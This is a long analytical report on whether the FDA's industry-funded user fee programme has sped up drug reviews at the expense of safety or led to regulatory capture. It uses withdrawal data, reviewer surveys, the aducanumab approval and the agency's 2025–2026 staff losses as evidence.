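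Other data could help separate the effects of rushing from the difficulty of the case. Researchers could measure how hard each case looked before the deadline got close, for example by counting the unresolved safety questions at the FDA's mid-review meeting, and then compare equally difficult drugs. They could also look for time pressure unrelated to the drug, such as a team with four goal dates in one week or a statistician who resigns halfway through. If drugs reviewed under those conditions have more safety problems, rushing is the likely cause. Records of the hours spent on each file would also help, as would a list of the issues still open when the senior official signed. Much of this information is held inside the agency and unavailable to outside researchers.

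The published evidence only partly settles the question. Carpenter and colleagues also compared deadline drugs with drugs approved after a similar number of months before the fee law, and report that this supports their conclusion. But reviews were slower then, so a drug approved within a year was probably an easy case. They also looked for signs of haste, and found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Within the deadline period, drugs approved just before the goal date seemed to go to a committee less often than the rest, but the difference was significant in only one of two models.

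Research on orphan drugs shows that differences between drugs can make comparisons of their safety misleading. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers 1999 to 2018, found in a simple comparison that serious safety problems were more common among drugs with priority review. But when the analysis considered several features of each drug together, priority review did not independently predict these problems. The strongest predictors were a boxed warning at approval and approval for long-term use.

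### Withdrawals before and after the fee law

The example suggests a way around the problem. If deadlines only change the order in which drugs win approval, the share of all drugs that run into trouble should stay the same. If they make reviewers careless, it should rise. GAO compared the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the law. It published rates for four-year periods and counts for eight-year ones, and together they imply these figures:

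| Years of approval | New drugs approved | Later withdrawn | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.39% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 1.96% |
| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.56% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.34% |

The withdrawal rate more than tripled between the last two periods, and the review goals became tighter in 1997. But the increase amounts to five drugs. If the nine withdrawals since 1993 had been spread at random among the drugs of those years, there would have been about a one in ten chance of seven or more falling in the later period. The rate was also above 4% in the late 1980s, before any fees or goal dates. Over the full eight years on each side of the law, it went from 3.10% to 3.47%, a difference of less than one drug. The FDA objected that this was not a real increase, which seems right on the eight-year figures.

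The counts may understate later problems, because the newest drugs had been on the market for only a few years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review, cites research showing that only half of new black-box warnings came within seven years of a drug's launch.

Withdrawals are also a crude measure of a bad review. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until safer alternatives arrived, while the FDA had Raxar taken off the market after relatively few reports because alternatives already existed. Doctors prescribed Seldane, an older drug, with medicines that its label warned against. As approval sped up, more new drugs went on sale first in the United States, including 49% of those the FDA approved from 1996 to 1998, so side effects that might once have appeared abroad appeared in Americans instead.

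Later work covers more drugs and longer periods. Frank and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2014 that black-box warnings and withdrawals had both increased in the era of faster approval. An article critical of industry funding in *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, cites their paper but concludes that the effect on approvals goes beyond the money and probably owes much to the changes in law, regulation and attitudes that came with each renewal. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these influences. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed a significant safety action. Without a comparable group of medicines that had slower reviews, this figure cannot show how much the deadlines contributed.

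*How safe are new drugs?* examined drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 and found no change in the share eventually withdrawn, which was 4.2% overall. From 1998 to 2011, reports of side effects rose by 799%, while retail prescriptions rose by 107%. If monitoring had got better at catching dangerous drugs, the withdrawal rate could have stayed flat even if review had become less strict. The study concludes that only Health Canada's internal documents could settle the question.

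### The December effect

Regulators also respond to deadlines other than goal dates, such as the end of the year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64% came in December, more than twice the 8.3% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also jumped at the end of each month and before national holidays, and the drugs approved in these periods had more safety problems afterwards.

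This evidence partly addresses the question of hard cases, because there is no obvious medical reason for difficult drugs to finish their reviews just before a holiday. But staff could clear the easy files in the autumn and be left with the difficult ones in December. Companies may also hurry to submit before their financial year ends, and under the FDA's original 12-month goal those reviews would have fallen due the following December.

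The finding complicates the case against user fees, because the same bunching appears under five regulators with different laws. Cohen and colleagues stress that no specific administrative policy produces it. Abolishing the PDUFA goals would therefore presumably leave the December rush in place. Cohen and colleagues propose either making agencies spread approvals more evenly or holding some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval.

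### What reviewers said about time

The HHS Office of Inspector General asked FDA reviewers whether they felt rushed, which approval dates cannot show. Its report, *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), draws on 401 survey responses (a response rate of about 47%) and interviews with around 80 officials. Of those who answered the survey, 58% thought six months was too short for a priority review, and 25% thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Among staff with at least five years at the agency, 40% said the process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based review. Most blamed a lack of time.

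Some of the pressure came from goals added in the 1997 renewal for answering companies' questions and meeting with them while they were still developing a drug. FDA reviewers told GAO that one full meeting with a company took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, including preparation. The FDA was also losing staff, and companies could pay experienced reviewers more. From 1998 to 2000 the agency lost an average of 14.1% of its mathematical statisticians each year, compared with less than 4% at two other federal health agencies.

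The inspector general found signs that reviews were rushed near the end, as Carpenter and colleagues also suspected. For the 15 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA's drug centre approved in fiscal 2001, 27% of label changes arrived in the last 14 days of review. Advisory committee meetings on new drugs fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were submitting fewer applications by then, but managers also said they had little time for meetings. About a fifth of the reviewers said their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions only to a small extent or not at all.

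But 18% of respondents to the same survey said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approving it, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality, according to results published by PEER, an advocacy group for public employees. And 36% were at best somewhat confident that final decisions adequately assessed safety. The question about pressure doesn't establish who applied it or whether the reservations were sound, and senior officials sometimes overrule a reviewer for good reasons.

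More than half of the reviewers did not reply, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The inspector general also reported that 78% of respondents had confidence in the FDA's decisions on whether drugs work. In interviews, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the goals. The inspector general did not look for evidence of harm to patients and found none. The report suggested that the FDA consider adding one or two months to the standard review, or to any review that used an advisory committee.

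### What faster approval was worth

A longer review can also harm patients who need the drug in the meantime. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) sets out a method for weighing speed against safety and applies it to the fee law. In an earlier version, Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access under the first two fee laws saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies submitted while those laws were in force and later withdrew.

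Philipson and colleagues meant the second figure as an extreme upper bound. To calculate it, they attributed every withdrawal to the fee law and assumed that no patient benefited from any of the withdrawn drugs. Even under these assumptions, the law's estimated benefits comfortably exceeded its harms.

The benefit, however, is an estimate of the economic gain to patients and companies, including profits, converted into years of life, rather than a count of people who lived longer. Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The conversion used $100,000 for a year of life ($18 billion divided by 180,000). At $300,000, which roughly matches the higher safety cost, the same gain equals only 60,000 to 103,000 years, and the low end of that range is only slightly above 56,000.

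The estimate of harm has a more serious weakness because it relies on side-effect reports collected by the FDA, and doctors and patients never report most side effects. Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004, shows how much harm the estimate could miss. Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, about 44% of them fatal. Even the lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. If each person who died lost only five years of life, Vioxx alone would account for about 194,000 lost years. That is more than three times the supposed upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs, and enough to cancel the low estimate of the benefit.

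That calculation has weaknesses too. Graham and colleagues extrapolated from the records of one Californian health plan to the whole country, and an FDA official publicly dismissed the estimated deaths as the product of a mathematical model. To blame the fee law for those deaths, researchers would also have to show that a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or put a stronger warning on its label, and nobody has shown that.

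## The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab and the charge that fees captured the FDA

Counts of warnings and withdrawals show little of what happens inside a review, but for the drug aducanumab, much of that is public. Two committees of the House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating its approval, and their staff went through more than 500,000 pages from the FDA and the manufacturer, Biogen. The documents show senior FDA officials working very closely with Biogen and sidelining the agency's statisticians. Critics of industry funding cite the drug as a sign that companies have captured the FDA, but the documents give little reason to blame industry fees.

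### From stopped trials to a joint analysis

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen began two large trials of identical design in 2015 and stopped both in March 2019, because an independent committee's interim analysis suggested they were unlikely to show a benefit even if they ran to the end.

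More results came in after that analysis, and the full data from the two trials conflicted. In Study 302, patients on the high dose declined 22% less over 18 months than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. In Study 301, the high dose did not help.

In May 2019 Alfred Sandrock, Biogen's head of research, shared findings from the trials with Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. Over the next year they had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce.

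They looked for reasons why Study 301 had failed. Its high-dose group might by chance have included too many patients who were declining fast, and fewer of its patients had received the full dose for long enough. Such explanations can be right, but an analyst who already knows the results can usually find one, which is why companies are supposed to specify the analysis before they see the data.

Biogen kept the minutes of the working meetings and emailed them to the FDA. At least 66 of the calls and email exchanges had no official record. The health department's inspector general later found only five documented meetings in the FDA's file for the drug, for a period when the House investigators had counted at least 40 (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025).

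An internal FDA review later found the collaboration consistent with agency policy, given Dunn's assessment that Study 302 was possibly "a home run". The House committees objected that the FDA had agreed to work with Biogen before anyone had done the analysis that might support that assessment.

### How the statisticians lost the argument

FDA statisticians were part of the working group at first. House Oversight Democrats published the attendance list for the first meeting, in July 2019, and it includes Tristan Massie, the drug's statistical reviewer. That September, Massie told colleagues that the data did not amount to substantial evidence of effectiveness, the legal standard for approval. The group stopped inviting the statisticians around October, after they had raised their doubts, and nobody consulted them about the final details of the statistical models.

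Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and the FDA called a meeting of outside experts for that November. Normally the agency and the company each write a briefing document. This time they wrote one together, which the FDA had done only nine times before, always for cancer drugs and in cases where its staff broadly agreed. The statisticians received the draft two or three days before their comments were due. In one exchange, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document.

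Massie told the panel there was "no compelling, substantial evidence of treatment effect or disease slowing" and called for another study, as RAPS reported. The 11 voting members largely agreed.

| Question to the panel | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302 alone strongly support effectiveness? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support it? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence of an effect on amyloid plaques? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
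| Taking everything together, is Study 302 primary evidence of effectiveness? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members also rebuked the FDA for an analysis that one called "terrifically one-sided" and that paid little attention to the agency's statistician, according to Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* A month later, the consumer group Public Citizen (2020) complained that the collaboration had "dangerously compromised the independence and objectivity" of senior staff. The group's letters prompted the FDA's internal review, which found nothing improper in the contacts before Biogen applied but concluded that a joint document was the wrong choice when the agency's offices disagreed.

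### Approval by another route

In April 2021 an internal FDA council also gave an unfavourable opinion on ordinary approval for the drug. Within three weeks, officials switched to accelerated approval, which they had barely considered until then. Under this pathway, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease because it changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit.

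The surrogate for aducanumab was the reduction in amyloid plaques. In guidance from 2018, still in force at the time, the FDA said there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that such a change would predict a benefit. Dunn had told the outside panel that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate. Neither that panel nor the internal council discussed accelerated approval, because nobody had raised it with them.

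The head of the FDA's drug centre and most other senior officials at the deciding meeting supported the switch. Sylva Collins, the director of biostatistics, opposed any approval. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA Officials Ignored Scientific Concerns When Approving an Alzheimer's Drug* cites a memo in which she explained why. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 and gave Biogen until August 2029 to finish the confirmatory trial.

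Three panel members resigned in protest. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". Several large hospitals declined to use the drug, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, agreed to pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen, which had estimated peak sales of $18 billion a year, sold $3 million worth in 2021. In January 2024 it withdrew the drug, AJMC (2025) reported, and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will never show whether aducanumab works.

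Janet Woodcock, then acting commissioner, called the evidence "very, very solid" and attributed the controversy to "process problems", according to Citeline's *Woodcock Attributes Aduhelm Approval Controversy To 'Process Problems'*. The choice of surrogate later gained some support from lecanemab, a similar drug that Biogen helped develop. It also clears amyloid, and a confirmatory trial verified its benefit in 2023. But a surrogate that predicts benefit for one drug may not do so for another, and officials did not have the lecanemab result when they approved aducanumab.

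### Capacity without influence

By most of the measures in the opening section, the FDA had enough capacity to review aducanumab. Its statisticians had the raw data and the skill to reanalyse it. They identified the main weakness 21 months before the approval, so hiring ten more statisticians would probably have changed nothing.

The FDA's scientists also disagreed among themselves. The clinical lead and the clinical pharmacologists had read the same file and thought the drug deserved ordinary approval. An agency needs someone who can overrule a reviewer, or every discipline would hold a veto. The more serious failure came earlier, when the working group shaped the analysis without the people most likely to object to it. The outside panel then received a document that played down their objections.

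HHS OIG looked for similar problems in 24 accelerated approvals and found them in three, including aducanumab. The review team for eteplirsen, a drug for a fatal muscle disease, judged its effect on the surrogate too small to predict a benefit. The head of the drug centre approved it anyway, arguing partly that the company would otherwise run out of money for research, and the commissioner upheld the decision. Reviewers of the third drug, which was meant to prevent premature birth, were sceptical at first but were persuaded after three rounds of review. The drug later failed its confirmatory trial and stayed on sale for almost four more years.

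The other 21 approvals raised no such concerns. BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) notes that the inspector general found no malfeasance and no systemic problem. The inspector general chose ten of the drugs because people had raised concerns about them, so the sample cannot show how common such problems are among all accelerated approvals. It also understates how much one approval can influence later ones. A reviewer of a later drug for the same muscle disease doubted the evidence, but felt bound by the approval of eteplirsen and others like it.

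Outsiders could follow the dispute over aducanumab because the FDA publishes its reviews and its advisory panel met in public. If the whole process had been confidential, the public would have learned only that an expert agency had studied the data and approved the drug.

### Dependence on fee income

Donald Light, a sociologist at Rowan University, calls industry funding "a fundamental conflict of interest" and an example of institutional corruption. He argues that a funding arrangement can turn an agency away from its purpose even if nobody takes a bribe. With the drug-policy researcher Joel Lexchin and the legal scholar Jonathan Darrow, he has also argued that user fees made drug companies the FDA's main clients. Before he became health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. complained that the fees gave the industry control over the agency's funding. But the renewal proposal released in August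 2026 by the FDA, which is part of Kennedy's department, would reduce the fees only slightly.

The FDA earns nothing extra by approving any single application, as its defenders point out. The more serious worry is that an agency that gets most of its budget from one industry may become reluctant to upset that industry.

If fees capture regulators, those that depend more on fees might approve more drugs. Demasi (2022) compared six regulators in *From FDA to MHRA*, an investigation for the *BMJ*.

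| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by expedited routes, 2020 | Routinely receives patient-level data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% | No |
| United States | 65% | 69% | 68% | Yes |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 86% | 98.5% | 36% | No |
| European Union | 89% | 88% | 50% | No |
| Australia | 96% | 94% | 20% | No |

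The American approval rate is for the FDA's drug centre. The agency's centre for vaccines and other biological products approved only 29%. The 65% figure for fees is a share of the FDA's whole budget for human drugs, so it is lower than the 78% that Kish gave for the cost of drug review in 2025.

The three regulators with the largest fee shares approved at least 88% of applications, while Canada and the United States approved fewer. That fits the critics' argument, but the comparison covers only five regulators. Approval rates also depend on how many companies withdraw weak applications before a decision, and on whether they have already applied elsewhere. The use of expedited routes does not follow the fee shares at all. The FDA uses them most, while Australia's regulator, which receives almost no public money, is near the bottom.

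Aducanumab is a small test of whether industry funding makes a regulator more likely to approve a drug. The European agency gets 89% of its budget from industry, a larger share than the FDA does, but it never approved the drug. Biogen withdrew its application there in April 2022, ten months after the FDA approved it.

Fee income alone is at best a hint of only one of the three signs of capture in the opening section, a consistent tilt. The FDA's drug centre turned down almost a third of the applications it decided, which suggests that it does not approve whatever a fee-paying company submits. But the table only counts decisions and does not show whether they were right. An agency could reject many poor applications and still be too lenient with doubtful ones.

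Lexchin suggests that reviewers may rush because they fear a missed deadline would jeopardise the agency's revenue. A late decision carries no automatic financial penalty, so if the fear has a basis, it is the talks held every five years in which companies discuss the FDA's performance and what they will pay for next.

### Industry's place in the fee talks

Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, told Demasi that PDUFA is "the worst kind of arrangement" because each renewal gives companies a say in the goals the FDA is judged by. Davis thinks this explains why the agency focuses on ever faster decisions, even for drugs that offer patients little that is new. Demasi also cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argued in a 2022 analysis that three decades of reliance on fees have contributed to lower standards of evidence and harmed patients.

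Industry action is easy to prove here, since the law itself provides for companies to negotiate with the FDA. It is harder to show that the talks pulled the agency away from a standard. The 1997 law that renewed the fees also stated that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence could be enough for approval, where the FDA had usually wanted two trials. Officials who favoured ordinary approval of aducanumab relied on this kind of reasoning, with Study 302 as the good trial and a smaller, earlier one as support. But Congress passed that change, and Carpenter proposes defining the public interest as whatever the legislature wrote into law. Under that test, the FDA did not depart from the public interest by following the looser rule. The test therefore misses influence that companies exert before a bill becomes law.

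AIDS patients had also demanded faster review, and people with untreatable diseases are still harmed more by a year's delay than by a fee. Only the companies negotiate the text of the FDA's commitments, but patients often want the same ones, which makes it difficult to say whom the agency is serving when it agrees to them.

The fee agreements also encourage contact between the FDA and drug companies. The June 2019 meeting on aducanumab was a "Type C" meeting, one of four kinds that the fee programme defines and provides good practice for. But the programme did not require the FDA to spend the next year analysing the data alongside Biogen.

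On this evidence, companies influence the FDA's agenda, particularly its attention to speed and to meetings with them. There is much less evidence that the negotiations affect its decision on a particular drug.

### Later jobs and later payments

In a 2016 *BMJ* paper, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, two doctors then at Oregon Health & Science University, used LinkedIn and other public sources to trace the later careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood drugs from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 26 had left the agency, and 15 of the 26 (27% of the whole group) went on to work or consult for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

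In The Scientist's *Q&A*, Prasad worried that the prospect of such a job "may make you more likely to want to be agreeable". The study was not designed to detect impropriety and found none. It did not compare the reviewers with a group such as cancer specialists who left universities, many of whom presumably also joined companies. To test for bias, researchers would have to check whether the reviewers who later moved had approved more doubtful drugs than those who stayed. Bien and Prasad wanted to include reviewers who had turned drugs down, but the FDA keeps its reviews of rejected drugs secret.

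The hope of being hired could also make a reviewer more rigorous, because catching what everyone else missed may impress a future employer.

Moves from the FDA to industry are most common among the agency's top officials. Demasi reports that nine of ten past commissioners between 2006 and 2019 took roles linked to drug companies. According to Medical Xpress' *FDA staff leaving for industry jobs given 'behind the scenes' lobbying advice* (2024), emails obtained by the *BMJ* show that the FDA told staff leaving for industry they could still try to influence the agency if they stayed behind the scenes.

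Former officials defend FDA staff's moves to industry. Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA second-in-command, told KFF Health News that so many people check each decision that one person would struggle to do anything improper unnoticed. He added that companies with former FDA staff submit better research, which helps patients. Margaret Hamburg, a former commissioner, thought the public's suspicion hurt everyone and found it unfortunate that people wanted a complete division between the agency and industry. Sharfstein's first argument looks weaker after aducanumab, because several offices checked that drug and the one that objected most firmly lost its place in the working group.

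Outside advisers may also have something to gain. In *Science* in 2018, the journalist Charles Piller examined payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on drugs. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that drug companies later paid 66 of them, and 26 received more than $100,000, according to Medical Xpress (2018). One received $1.9 million from a company after serving on the panel that backed its drug. A later payment does not show that an adviser sold a vote, because companies also pay respected specialists for ordinary research and advice, and the FDA tends to choose such specialists for its panels.

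The evidence is better on ties that exist at the time of the vote. A 15-year study that Demasi cites found that panel members whose only financial interest was in the company applying were more likely to vote for its drug. On aducanumab, however, the outside advisers were among the strictest judges, and the officials who overruled them were full-time public employees.

*The Political Sociology of NICE*, a study of the British body that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost, treats a revolving door as a sign of possible capture, not as proof that any individual favoured industry. Researchers have established that the revolving door at the FDA creates an opportunity for capture, but they have not yet linked later industry jobs to worse approvals. None of the House committees' findings about aducanumab concerns a job offer.

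### Working side by side

Kwak's idea of cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of those they deal with, fits aducanumab best. For a year the neuroscience office spoke to Biogen constantly and stopped including its own statisticians in the discussions. Biogen sought close contact, and its internal papers describe a "high-touch engagement strategy with regulators". The FDA's use of amyloid went against its written guidance, and its record-keeping fell short of its own procedures. Two of the three signs of capture are present: a departure from a standard, and action by the company that could plausibly have contributed to it.

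But it was Dunn who suggested the formal meeting, and FDA officials who wrote that a joint effort would be best. The officials also had their own motive, since they wanted a drug that would be the first to alter the course of Alzheimer's disease, and patients had pleaded for one.

The breadth of the drug's label is hard to explain as a favour to Biogen. The company had tested aducanumab only in people with mild symptoms, yet the FDA proposed approving it for Alzheimer's disease in general. Biogen's staff feared that such a broad label would damage the company's credibility, but they accepted it with "NO plan to push back", in the words of an internal document. The FDA narrowed the label a month after approval. Officials who offer a company more than it thinks it can justify are probably acting on conviction, which is compatible with cultural capture but does not prove it.

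The FDA told Fortune (2022) that it is "the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" to get the information it needs. That is fair as a general rule, because a reviewer who never speaks to the company will misunderstand parts of the file, and a company that learns early of a flaw in its trial can correct it. But aducanumab's trials were already over, so talking to the company could no longer help it correct them.

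There is little evidence of a consistent tilt. Apart from aducanumab, eteplirsen is the clearest example in the inspector general's sample of senior officials overruling a review team. Patients played a large part in that case too, and most panel members who voted for the drug cited their testimony. An older survey suggests that pressure on staff may be more widespread than open disputes. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency physicians, reports that 18.4% of FDA scientists in the survey said they had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or alter information or conclusions in official documents. The figure does not show who asked them or whether any company stood to benefit.

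Defenders of the FDA also argue that the agency protects its reputation because its approval would mean little if doctors stopped trusting it. Doctors and insurers did distrust the approval of aducanumab, and the drug hardly sold. But they acted after the approval, and could do so only because they had read the FDA's published reviews. Reputation is a weaker check when the file and the reviewers' reasoning stay secret.

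### What the proposed remedies would change

*Prescrire*, an independent French drug bulletin, argues in its response to European fee reform that public funding is crucial to the independence of medicines agencies. Paying for review entirely from taxes would end the dependence on fees and remove companies' reason to negotiate. It would not affect reviewers' later jobs or their daily contact with companies. Congress would also have to replace about $1.5 billion a year in fees, and it has barely raised the FDA's appropriations in recent years. If Congress replaced only part of that money, the agency would be more independent of industry but have fewer people to read the dossiers.

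Davis would accept either general taxation or a levy on drug companies. The annual program fee, which supplies most of the fee revenue, is already close to a pooled levy, so pooling the rest would change little by itself. The system would improve if Congress or an independent body set the total and the performance goals without first asking the companies to agree.

Giving the public seats in the fee negotiations would address the same problem more cheaply. Patient and consumer groups could ask for commitments that companies have no reason to propose, such as a study of drugs that the FDA approved too readily. But some of these groups also take industry money, so there would need to be rules on who may fill the seats. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) investigates such funding behind the representatives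 on FDA panels and points out that the agency has paid less attention to it than to scientists' conflicts. At public hearings on cancer drugs, 31 of the 103 speakers whom Prasad and a colleague could identify had financial ties to the company seeking approval.

The obvious ways to limit the revolving door between the FDA and industry are longer waiting periods and a ban on advising a new employer about how to influence the agency. The FDA already applies a waiting period to senior officials. Extending it to ordinary reviewers would make the agency less attractive to specialists who can earn more elsewhere, so Congress would probably have to pay them better. Publishing the names of the reviewers on rejected applications would cost far less and would let researchers check whether reviewers who leave for industry are more lenient.

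None of these would have stopped the FDA from working so closely with Biogen. Full records of every contact would help, and so would separate briefing documents and an outside opinion whenever a review office objects. Light goes further and proposes an independent drug safety board, like the bodies that investigate air accidents, with the money and authority to examine harm to patients.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before accelerated approval, and ordered it to set up an internal council to keep its use of the pathway consistent. The inspector general recommended that the council meet whenever reviewers cannot agree or an outside panel raises serious concerns, according to BioPharma Dive. The FDA rejected that recommendation but accepted another, on keeping better records of meetings. The inspector general closed both on 18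 May 2026, listing the one on records as implemented and the one on the council as unimplemented. In a similar dispute today, no fixed rule would require the officials who favour approval to consult the council.

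## The FDA's staff losses of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the FDA lost nearly a fifth of the staff in its two main review centres, while drug companies continued to pay their fees. In the earlier aducanumab case, senior officials had sidelined statisticians whom the agency still employed. The staff losses are an imperfect test of how far industry money protects confidential review, because the agency's leaders and policies changed at the same time and most of the figures cover only the first year.

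### Who left

In April 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, announced about 10,000 layoffs across his department, around 3,500 of them at the FDA. Other staff resigned or retired early. *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount* (Eglovitch, 2025) gives each centre's net loss for the fiscal year, which is all departures minus new hires. The year-end totals come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, and the starting totals are the year-end totals plus the net losses.

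| Centre | Start of fiscal 2025 | Net loss | End of fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 6,044 | 1,093 (18%) | 4,951 |
| Biological products | 1,373 | 224 (16%) | 1,149 |
| Both | 7,417 | 1,317 (18%) | 6,100 |

The two centres together had gained 364 people the year before. Steven Grossman, a consultant on FDA policy, told Eglovitch that the remaining staff would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work. He thought this would take several years, if it was possible at all. Reviews are hard to shorten. An application for a new active ingredient or biological product takes the FDA an average of 7,849 staff hours to review, or nearly a year's work for four people.

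More than half of the departures came in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, so the drug centre's payroll averaged only about 4% below its starting level over the year. But many of the people who left the payroll in the summer had stopped working months earlier, because the agency had put them on administrative leave. The loss of working staff therefore began sooner and averaged more than 4%, so the fiscal 2025 results are more useful than the payroll average suggests for judging how the centre performs with a fifth fewer staff.

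The FDA could not easily replace the staff it lost. In return for fees, it had promised companies that it would create 352 new posts over five years. It was due to fill 44 of them in fiscal 2025 but filled 17, because a presidential order had paused federal hiring and the agency could not advertise to outsiders. The gain in staff may be smaller than 17, since the FDA also counts current employees who move into these posts as hires.

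By November 2025 the agency was trying to fill 1,050 posts, including jobs for reviewers and inspectors, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*. A year later, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency had more than 1,000 vacancies. These may not be the same posts, but the agency was still short of staff. In October 2026, RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some staff also feared a new performance assessment was a prelude to more layoffs.

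### The people around the reviewers

The health department said its layoffs would spare drug reviewers and inspectors. But the cuts reached people they depend on, such as project managers, policy staff, librarians and inspection support staff.

Robert Pollock, a regulatory consultant, told RAPS that project managers and similar staff are an applicant's first and only point of contact. Without them, a physician reviewing an application has to pursue missing data personally. Policy staff write guidance that helps review teams treat similar evidence alike, and librarians find published studies that reviewers can compare with the company's account. Inspectors need travel staff to book their visits to foreign factories. The agency lost 50 people who arranged travel and oversaw spending, then planned to hire contractors to replace them, according to a CBS News report cited by RAPS.

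The FDA's own list of missed commitments shows some of the damage. The agency postponed a public workshop on manufacturing data from May to September 2025 because the speakers and policy staff had been laid off or had left. An outside assessment of its hiring came out almost two months late, which the FDA blamed on unexpected departures. In the separate fee programme for generic animal drugs, the FDA could report official performance data only up to 7 September 2025, partly because of staff departures, and such gaps make the agency harder to check.

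The performance report shows how much paid time each office spent on work covered by the fee law. One staff-year is 2,080 hours.

| Office | Staff-years, 2024 | Staff-years, 2025 | Change | Paid by fees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Drugs (runs the reviews) | 1,334 | 1,313 | −2% | 95% |
| Translational Sciences (includes statisticians) | 581 | 597 | +3% | 88% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality (reviews manufacturing) | 460 | 443 | −4% | 89% |
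| Surveillance and Epidemiology (safety after approval) | 266 | 268 | +1% | 85% |
| Executive Programs (includes advisory panel support) | 65 | 52 | −21% | 95% |
| Pharmaceutical Quality Operations (factory inspections) | 155 | 128 | −18% | 30% |

These figures understate the losses because they count paid leave as time worked, but the differences between offices are still informative. The cuts seem to have followed a narrow idea of who counts as a reviewer more closely than the source of the money. Inspection, which relies mostly on appropriations, did shrink far more than review, as one would expect if fees protected the staff they paid for. But Executive Programs shrank the most, even though fees covered almost all of it.

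### Deadlines and meetings

The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. When fiscal 2025 ended, it was meeting eight of the ten for that year's applications. The two goals it was missing each covered few applications. One was for priority applications for drugs without a new active ingredient. There were eight of these, and one late decision meant the FDA could decide at most seven (87.5%) on time, short of the 90% goal. The other was for resubmitted applications to add a new use to an approved drug, where one of six decisions was late. The FDA blamed unusually high attrition for missed goals but also noted that the groups were small.

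The two late decisions and the eight goals the FDA met are too little evidence to tell whether review had broken down. By the end of September 2025, the agency had decided only about a quarter of the 157 new applications filed that year, leaving the rest to the smaller workforce of fiscal 2026.

Trade publications reported similar results for calendar year 2025. *It's About Time* (Silverman and Pham, 2026) reported that the FDA met nearly all its goal dates for novel products, and *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (Silverman, 2026) reported that median review times matched the goals. *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, an article by the consultancy The FDA Group, cites an Endpoints News analysis with the same result for all 53 novel drugs approved that year. Because that analysis covers only approved drugs, it leaves out any whose review stalled or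 ended in rejection, and probably makes the agency's performance look somewhat better than it was.

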